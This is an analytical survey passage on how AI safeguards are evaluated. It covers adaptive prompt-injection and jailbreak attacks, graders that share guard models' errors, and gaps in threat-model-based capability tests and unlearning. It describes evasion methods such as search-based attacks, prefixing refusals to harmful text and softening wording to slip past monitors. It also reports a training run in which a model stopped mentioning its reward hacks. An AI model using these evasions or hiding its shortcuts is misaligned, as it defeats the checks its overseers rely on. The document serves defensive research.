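The largest test of this kind on language models is reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

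All the attacks followed the same loop: propose some prompts, score the results, keep the most promising and use them to propose more. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- **Gradient search** adjusts a string much as GCG does. They found it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks. For each target they ran 32 sessions of five attempts, using an attacker model with no safety training. They also gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
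- **Evolutionary search** has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, with a limit of 800 queries to the target.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, to test the seven defences that are add-ons to AI agents. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with evolutionary search for two of the four models they used.

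| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
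| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which both rely on training with known attacks, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt.

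Data Sentinel is a more awkward case, because its developers had tested it with adaptive attacks and found that it missed almost none. It checks whether a piece of text can distract a model from repeating a secret word. Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. As with the image classifiers, the value of an adaptive test depended on the skill of the attacker who ran it.

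The GPT-5 Mini columns show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The attack never worked on that model, even with no defence, so a developer who added any of the seven defences could have reported a perfect score. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both with no defence and with PromptGuard.

Fixed attacks weren't always so misleading. Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the 1% matches the result for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack was enough to show that Spotlighting did little, since its success rate fell only from 30% to 28%.

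Some defences also reduced the search's success rate. With PIGuard, it fell from 100% to 71% on Gemini and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues report that results varied a lot between runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. PIGuard also made the Gemini agent complete far fewer ordinary tasks, 39% instead of 74%.

People were the most effective attackers. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

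Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. Hidden instructions then can't change which actions it takes, so the attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often must read something before it knows what to do next. Still, the failure of all twelve tested defences is much weaker evidence about defences that limit what a hijacked agent can do than about those that depend on a model noticing or resisting an attack.

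### Is it adaptation or just more attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts and computing power than a fixed test set allows, so a higher success rate might come mostly from those extra resources rather than from adaptation.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Their adaptive attacks had success rates above 50% against all eight. Comparing these attacks with ordinary injections overstates the effect of adaptation, because the adaptive attacks also included an optimised string. For two defences, they also tried strings optimised without taking the defence into account, which partly separates the effect of adaptation from that of optimisation.

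| Defence | Agent | Optimised, not adapted | Optimised and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for text that reads like gibberish | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for text that reads like gibberish | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording of untrusted text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording of untrusted text | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Adaptation therefore explains a large part of the result. It also worked against the Protect AI detector, which flagged 61% of the ordinary injections but only 1% of the adapted ones for the Vicuna agent and 10% for the Llama agent. Zhan and colleagues had full access to the models and the defences, and did not test defences in combination. Nasr and colleagues later reported that their attacks still got past a combination of several detectors.

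In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied attackers that learn from their failures. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as one in which an AI reviewer must not accept a certain paper, and had language models attack one another. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and saw the reply to each, while the defender had no memory of earlier attempts.

| Defending model | Success on the first attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
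|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so the second column depends on how many attempts Jain and colleagues chose to allow. The abstract on the ICML website gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Repetition alone could produce numbers like these. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 14% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. Jain and colleagues checked this on three scenarios by hiding the earlier attempts and replies from some attackers. Attackers who could see this history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the others succeeded in none with the same 15 attempts. The sample is small, and two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference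 is still clear if only the other 11 are counted.

### How realistic is an attacker with unlimited resources?

Because no attacker has unlimited time and computing power, a developer might reasonably object that a test should resemble the attackers a product will actually face. Similarly, a lock that a professional could pick in a week may still keep out nearly every burglar.

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power. They say they want to find out whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break, and that computer security has long assumed a capable attacker who knows the system's design. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but only if the amount is far beyond anyone's reach, not a few days on rented processors.

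A better reply from their results is that the attacks needed few attempts. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it typically took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence, and a patient amateur could send that many in an afternoon.

These attackers had other advantages besides the number of attempts. The search received the detectors' confidence scores, which a company would not normally show to users. Knowledge of the defence also helped. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time with a full one. People can get such access to an open-weight model by downloading and studying it, but they usually can't get it to a commercial service. A company can also suspend an account after a run of suspicious requests, while these attackers could use all their attempts.

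Which attacker to test against depends on what the developer wants to claim. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a low success rate for common attacks is fair evidence that a detector is useful in this way. But it isn't evidence that a model would withstand someone determined to get help with a weapon, who needs to succeed only once and can share the method afterwards.

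### Comparing results from different attackers

A harder objection to answer is that adaptive results are difficult to compare. If every defence needs its own attack, a defence may look strong only because its attacker was unskilled or gave up early. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the twelve defences.

In experiments by Jain and colleagues, success rates varied widely with the attacking model. With the same scenarios and defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Using all three uncovered about twice as many different successful attacks as using the best one alone, but took three times as many contests. Some of the difference in success rates may come from the attackers' own safeguards, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write certain attacks. A tester who relies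 on such a model could miss those attacks.

Even small details of a fixed test can make comparisons unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with earlier studies' grading methods, the length of the replies a tester collects could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. This was one of their reasons for building a standard benchmark.

A developer can make adaptive results easier to compare by keeping the attacker, the information it receives and the number of attempts the same across tests, then reporting how the success rate grows with each attempt. The results could show, for instance, that a defence raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from 15 to 50. But a standard attacker soon becomes another known attack. Nasr and colleagues say developers should not treat automated attacks like theirs as a target, and R2D2 is an example of what can happen when they do.

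Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed adaptive attack is therefore worth reporting only with an account of who tried, what they knew and how long they spent. Human effort is especially valuable here, and some companies run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for attacks that work. Testers also need to know a safeguard well enough to attack it, but without adopting its builders' assumptions.

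### What fixed attack sets are good for

A collection of known attacks is a sensible first test. It takes little effort to run, and failing it is enough to show that a safeguard is weak. It also gives every defence exactly the same inputs, which adaptive attackers can't do.

Fixed sets of attacks are also good for catching regressions, where a new version of a model is vulnerable to an attack that an earlier version resisted. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks three times against each of the three models. The attacks worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally beaten, but only 11.8% on the others. A developer therefore learns much more from attacks that have beaten its own models than from attacks collected against a competitor's.

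Only 67.2% of the replays succeeded, so about a third failed even though nobody had fixed anything. A developer who replays an old attack once and sees it fail therefore can't conclude that an update has solved the problem. Repeating each attack several times would help separate luck from a real improvement. Trying variations would also help, since training a model to refuse one recorded attack may leave it open to a slightly different version.

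## Graders that share the safeguard's errors

People can't read thousands of responses for every test, so the grader is often a language model. That model may have learned what counts as harmful from the same data as the safeguard.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to write a harmful response, and the guard model that checks responses lets it through. The grader then makes the same mistake and labels the response safe. The team counts the attack as a failure, which improves the safeguard's score.

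Suppose the hypothetical team has 1,000 harmful responses. Its guard model blocks 900 and passes 100, a true miss rate of 10%. Its grader would label 200 of the 1,000 safe if it graded them all. The table shows how the guard model's and grader's mistakes could overlap.

| | Independent errors: grader says harmful | Independent errors: grader says safe | Correlated errors: grader says harmful | Correlated errors: grader says safe |
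|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model blocks | 720 | 180 | 780 | 120 |
| Guard model passes | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The team counts an attack as successful only if the guard model passes the response and the grader calls it harmful. It therefore measures 8% if the errors are independent and 2% if they are correlated, although the grader misses 20% of harmful responses in both cases. If m is the guard model's miss rate and g the grader's, then:

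measured rate = m × (1 − g) − Cov

Here Cov is the covariance between the two models' misses. In the correlated case it is 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the measured miss rate is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.02. If the team used the guard model as its own grader, with the same settings, the measured miss rate would be 0%.

To find out whether the grader shares the guard model's errors, the team has to check it on harmful responses that the guard model passed. The grader catches 80% of these if it doesn't share the errors and 20% if it does. A random sample of all harmful responses would not reveal the problem, because the grader would catch 80% of them either way.

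Graders also make the opposite mistake of counting a useless response as harmful, so a measured attack success rate can be too high as well as too low.

### Several graders, the same responses

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six graders on two sets of responses with human labels. One set has 400 responses, including refusals. The other, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses with no explicit refusals, 73 of which human labellers judged to be successful jailbreaks. Five of the graders need a general-purpose language model to judge responses. Mu used the same one for all five, an "uncensored" model that was less likely to refuse to read harmful material.

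JADES did best on both sets, with 92.3% and 95.2% accuracy. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. StrongREJECT's grader came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. It first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On JailMeter-Eva its accuracy was 85.5%, but more than a third of the attacks it counted as successful had failed.

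Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built that second set in *JailMeter* to test their own grader, which extracts the relevant parts of a response before judging them. The table shows some of their results, with the last column calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Grader | Accuracy | Successful jailbreaks caught | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, after a filter for refusals | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
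| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% | About 8% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 22% |
| HarmBench, using a prompted model | 79.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |
| Human labels | – | – | 22% |

Llama Guard's accuracy looks respectable only because 257 of the 330 attacks failed. A grader that labeled every response safe would have the same score. If a developer had used Llama Guard in this way as both safeguard and grader, all 73 harmful responses would have reached the attacker, and the developer would have reported a perfect result.

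Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Llama Guard checks whether a response breaks Meta's safety policy, while the human labels record whether it gives a complete answer to the malicious question. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy does not cover every kind of malicious question. This gap seems unlikely to explain all 73 misses, and a score of exactly zero is odd enough that there may also be a fault in the set-up.

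The choice of judge model also matters. StrongREJECT's F1 on these 330 responses was 37.5% when Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and 85.0% when Mu used a different model. Huang and colleagues blamed the low score on criteria that were too abstract, but Mu's result suggests that the rubric can work well. GPT-4o mini was also grading responses it had written, which may have made it lenient. Self-grading can't fully explain the low score, because JailMeter also used GPT-4o mini and caught 94.5% of the successful jailbreaks.

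JailMeter did less well in Mu's test, ranking below JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench on the dataset its makers had labelled. Mu warns that each dataset came from the makers of one of the six graders, who may have relied on the same idea of a successful jailbreak for both the dataset and the grader. JADES did best on its rival's dataset as well as its own, so a shared idea of success probably doesn't explain its lead.

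### Refusals that hide harm

Mu and Huang measured how often graders are wrong, but not whether they are wrong about the same responses as a safeguard. Guard models such as Llama Guard are used as both graders and safeguards, so a weakness common to many guard models would cause both to misjudge the same responses.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) describes one such weakness. Builders of training data often get their safe examples from models that refuse harmful requests, and their harmful examples from models without safety training. As a result, refusals in the data are almost always labelled safe. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard model trained on such data could learn to treat any response with refusal wording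 as safe, whatever else it contains.

To test this, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to harmful responses and left the harmful content unchanged. They tried three refusals and, for comparison, three sentences that were not refusals. The table shows how often at least one of the three, placed at the start of a response, changed a guard model's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Training data | Changed by a refusal | Changed by another sentence |
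|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 67.4% of the harmful responses before the change. A single refusal changed its verdict on 37.7% of all the harmful responses, which would have left it catching only about 30%. The two models trained on Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe responses, were hardly affected. This is what one would expect if the training data caused the weakness, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the models differ in other ways too. Llama Guard 3, whose training data Meta has not disclosed, also has the weakness. In one setting, a refusal changed the smaller version's verdict on 39.1% of harmful responses.

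WildGuard and GuardReasoner could both pass a harmful response because it also contains a refusal. A team that uses WildGuard as its safeguard and GuardReasoner as its grader might therefore miss the same failure twice, even though the models come from different makers. An older kind of grader, which searches for refusal phrases, would pass such responses nearly every time. Feng and colleagues tested each guard model separately, so their figures don't show how often two of them would fail on the same response, or how often chatbots mix refusals with harmful content on their own.

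Feng and colleagues reduced the weakness without retraining the guard models, by suppressing a few of the models' internal components. Across seven models, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the models remained about as good as before at recognising real refusals.

### Missing the same requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, directly measured the overlap between safeguards. Karne wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim the same across all three. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. In all, it refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version.

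Karne then tested seven monitors on those 344. Four were guard models, and three read Gemma's internal activity. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The best let through 153 of the requests that Gemma answered, and the worst let through 321.

Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining monitors therefore helped little. No pair did better than the best single monitor at the same false-positive rate when a flag from either monitor was enough to flag a request. All seven combined let through 184 requests, more than the best one alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

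The likely cause is that the models treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne altered the internal activity of the guard model Qwen3Guard to resemble its activity on blunt requests, without changing the text. The share of answered indirect requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Gemma's internal measure of harm also fell as the wording became softer.

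These monitors were safeguards, but a grader that reads only the softened request could be misled in the same way. Karne avoided this by having the graders compare each answer with the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests, two graders agreed that Gemma had given at least one harmful answer.

### Who gets credit for a refusal

A safeguard can get too much credit even when the grader judges every response correctly. If a guarded chatbot refuses a harmful request, either the guard model blocked it or the chatbot refused because of its own training. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

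In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted them separately. A request that the guard model blocks never reaches the chatbot, so no refusal belongs to both:

guard model's share = blocks by the guard model / (blocks by the guard model + refusals by the chatbot)

They put WildGuard in front of two open-weight models that can read images and sent 100 harmful requests in each setting. The settings differed only in what WildGuard read.

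| What WildGuard read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the chatbot | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting can't occur in real use, because attackers don't send the plain request along with the disguised one. But a benchmark stores both versions, and the testing software may give the guard model the wrong one. In this experiment, the attack success rate was 25% to 48% when WildGuard read what the attacker had sent, and 1% when it read the plain request.

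In the image setting, WildGuard had nothing to judge because it reads only text. The chatbot's own refusals can hide this gap. With a text-only guard model, one chatbot system refused 91 of 100 harmful requests in images, and with a guard model that reads images, it refused all 100. The text-only model was responsible for none of the 91 refusals, while the other was responsible for 99 of the 100. When the chatbot was one that seldom refused, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guard model, 59% and 61% with two text-only ones, and 2% with the one that reads images.

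Zhang and colleagues found the same inflation in ECSO, a defence that describes an image in words, checks the chatbot's answer for harm and rewrites it if necessary. Its largest measured benefit was a 63-point drop in attack success. When ECSO could read only what the attacker had sent, the drop was 3 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the effect came from the rewriting step, where the chatbot responded to the plain request instead of the attack. The harm check, which Zhang and colleagues had expected to be responsible, made no significant difference.

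Reading the plain request did not help every defence. SemanticSmooth, which rewords a prompt in several ways and takes a majority vote on the responses, had nearly the same attack success rate under both methods.

This inflation appears even when the attack, the prompts and the grader stay the same, so it has a different cause from the inflation produced by the weak attacks that Nasr and colleagues criticised. A stronger attack might not expose it, because if the attacker only improved the disguise, the guard model would still receive the plain request. Testers would have to check what text reaches each part of the defence.

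Zhang and colleagues looked for this mistake in the code of four other projects and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions side by side without marking which is which, so the mistake is easy to make. But they found no published score that the mistake had inflated, and the only confirmed case is in their own measurements.

### When a grader's verdict becomes a training signal

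Developers also use graders during training to reward good responses and penalise bad ones. This can create shared errors where none existed before. If a model produces a kind of harmful response that the grader misses, training rewards that kind of response and the model produces more of it. A test that uses the same grader will miss these responses too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the pressure against reward hacks also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But features associated with hacking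 became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to how often certain words appeared, not the number of shortcuts. The share of reward hacks that the model mentioned fell less sharply, from 88.8% to 63.6%. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. That seems reasonable, though it rests on comparing two runs.

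One precaution is to train a model with one grader and test it with another, so that it cannot do well just by learning the first grader's quirks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) did this with four small models that carry out tasks using simulated tools. Two graders, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored thousands of attempts at these tasks for safety and helpfulness. About 84% of the improvement in safety remained after further training for helpfulness.

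The result suggests that the models had learned something both graders rated as safe. Plaut doesn't report how the models scored with the grader used to train them, so the size of any advantage from using the same grader is unknown. Scoring every model with both graders would measure it. Both graders also used the same list of possible risks for each task, so switching graders would not reveal a risk missing from that list.

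### Mixed panels and human graders

A panel of different graders could help if they make different mistakes. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), Jeon, Medler and colleagues at the consultancy PwC had seven graders vote on about 563,000 responses. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.23 for the whole panel, and 0.095 on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

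The graders' instructions seem to matter at least as much as the models behind them. The panel's StrongREJECT grader and a general safety grader both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but their agreement was only 0.033. Two graders on different companies' models, one of them following AILuminate's method, reached 0.668. A team that wants a varied panel should vary the rubrics as well as the models. But low agreement doesn't prove that the graders' errors are independent, because a grader judging how useful a response is will disagree with one judging whether it breaks a policy, even if neither makes a mistake.

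Jeon and colleagues used the votes to train a cheaper classifier. In one version, they kept only responses that either none or at least five of the seven graders had called harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805, but kappa was almost guaranteed to rise because they had discarded the responses on which the graders disagreed most. Harmful responses that all seven had called safe stayed in the training data with the wrong label.

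Another problem with their final test is that its labels describe the prompts, not the responses, so a chatbot's polite refusal of a harmful prompt counts as a harmful example. A classifier that correctly called the refusal safe would be marked wrong.

Human graders are less likely to share a guard model's reliance on blunt wording or refusal phrases, but they don't always agree with each other. The three people who labelled each response in Mu's larger set reached 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement. Paying people to read every response is also too expensive, so a team has to choose which ones to show them.

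The most useful responses to check are those that both the safeguard and the grader passed. Suppose 10,000 responses get past a guard model and the grader flags 50 as harmful. People then read a random sample of 300 from the other 9,950 and find that six are harmful. That 2% rate suggests that the grader missed about 199 harmful responses, which would bring the total to about 249, five times the grader's count. With only six found, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from roughly 70 to 430, but even the low end would more than double the original count. If people had read only the 50 flagged responses, they could have corrected false alarms but would have found none of the misses.

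The estimate still leaves out any harm that the human graders' instructions don't cover, as with AILuminate's raters, who must follow its written policies.

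## Dangerous-capability tests built from the threat models behind the mitigations

Developers use dangerous-capability tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be, so an omission is more serious in these tests than in a test of a guard model. If a capability test leaves out a way of causing serious harm, the developer may conclude that the model needs no special safeguards. The team that forgot wildlife trafficking at least had a guard model, which might have caught some of those requests.

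### From a threat model to a safeguard

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that link capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" threshold before deploying it, and to have safeguards even during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar thresholds, including one for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons.

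Readers can follow this kind of threshold from start to finish in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The threat model is an individual or small group with modest resources who tries to commit mass murder with a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential because it thinks AI could supply the knowledge and skills that such attackers lack. It considers chemical weapons less likely to cause harm on that scale. The report does not focus on radiological and nuclear weapons because Anthropic believes a lack of materials holds attackers back more than a lack of knowledge, though the company works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

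The tests then focus on the knowledge and skills that the threat model treats as obstacles. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Claude, while the other had Claude with its safeguards removed. Other tests gave the model long virology tasks or questions about virology images.

| Test | More capable model | Less capable model | Threshold for stronger safeguards |
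|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the group without Claude | 2.53 times (Claude Opus 4) | 1.70 times (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.8 times |
| One of the long virology tasks | 0.912 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 39.7% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | None (human experts score 22.1%) |

Anthropic gives its more capable models classifiers that read prompts and responses and block dangerous ones. It trained the classifiers "to target relevant uses of concern according to our threat models". Claude Sonnet 4 has only the baseline protections, such as refusal training, a usage policy and channels for reporting problems.

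Suppose the experts behind the threat model overlooked a route to a biological weapon. No test task would cover it, so a model could give serious help with that route and still score below every threshold. The model would then run without the classifiers. A more capable model would have classifiers because of its scores on other tasks, but their training data might also miss the route. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests about these weapons in general, which offers some protection in both cases.

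The same organisations also contributed at several stages. Anthropic consulted experts from Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on the threat model. Deloitte graded the planning trial and supplied the experts who red-teamed the models, and both organisations helped write the long virology tasks. Few organisations have the expertise for this work, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But if Deloitte's specialists considered a route implausible, it could be missing from the threat model, the tasks and the grading rubric.

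Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the model scored below the 2.8 threshold in the planning trial. Participants who used it scored 63%, give or take 13 points, compared with 25% for the group without Claude. At the top of that range, the ratio between the two scores would be about 3.0, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after similarly inconclusive tests. This caution is a response to unclear test results, so it can't help with a route that nobody tests.

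### Thresholds that describe one route

A threshold can also be so specific that a model could be dangerous without reaching it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human guidance. A model whose main skill was running scams would not fit that description, however much money its users stole. Meta's safety framework does list widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud among the catastrophic outcomes it is meant to prevent.

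Another example is Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which applies to models that can substitute for the scarce human experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this a reasonable primary scenario but worries about considering only that one. The planned safeguards are similarly limited, because Anthropic says they will cover the "most likely vectors for this threat". If it has misjudged which vectors are likely, the error could affect both the decision to add safeguards and what they cover.

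thezvi makes a broader objection to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. It lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or copying itself out of the company's control. One of its claims is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". thezvi argues that having an answer to eight listed threats is good evidence only if the list works like a held-out test, written without planning for those particular threats. Otherwise, the answers show how well Anthropic handles threats it has already thought about.

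The objection is right about what the list can prove, but it matters less for some safeguards than for others. A control that blocks one kind of backdoor is little evidence of safety against a threat missing from the list, but monitoring everything a model does could reveal such a threat if the monitor can recognise it as unusual.

### Fifty thousand people without a filter

A threat model can cover the right weapon but miss one of the ways people can reach the AI. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a news article about the August report, that these classifiers did not run until April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

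A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so nobody could find the problem by reviewing flagged conversations. Vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. According to the August report, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

Anthropic's February report had listed the exemptions from the classifiers. There were up to 10,000 for a life sciences company, some for a product serving US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred for other users. The contractors were far too numerous to belong to that last group.

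A capability test measures the model's knowledge, and an attack on the classifiers measures whether they detect a dangerous conversation. Neither would have exposed this gap, because neither checks whether the conversation reaches the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem when their guard model received a placeholder instead of the harmful request.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Constantin reports that all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Those figures are fairly reassuring for such a large number of exchanges, but only one model did the search, and the count leaves out any dangerous conversation it missed.

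### Removing knowledge and testing what is left

Much of the research on unlearning relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks, but not the most dangerous details.

The same paper presented an unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text and tries to leave its activity on other text unchanged. For biology, the researchers took the hazardous text from scientific papers on the same topics as the benchmark's questions. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1%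 to 57.1%.

The same topics therefore guided both the removal and the test. The model could retain knowledge of a hazardous topic missing from the benchmark without affecting the score. A low score may also mean either that the model lost the knowledge or that it merely stopped using it to answer that kind of question.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They fine-tuned RMU-treated models on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, which restored most of the lost ability. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

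Deeb and Roger (2024) used a stricter design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, so retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. Retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. A developer who only repeated the original questions would have missed nearly all of the recovered accuracy.

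These retests changed how the tester extracted the knowledge, but they still covered only the topics in their question sets. They are good evidence that unlearning hid knowledge on those topics, but can't show whether the original list of topics was complete.

Filtering the training data is more drastic, because the model never reads the hazardous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data, then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

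The researchers also improved the WMDP test, because models could answer some questions by spotting patterns in the answer options. They removed those questions and made another version that did not show the model the options. Without these changes, a filtered model could have kept a misleadingly high score.

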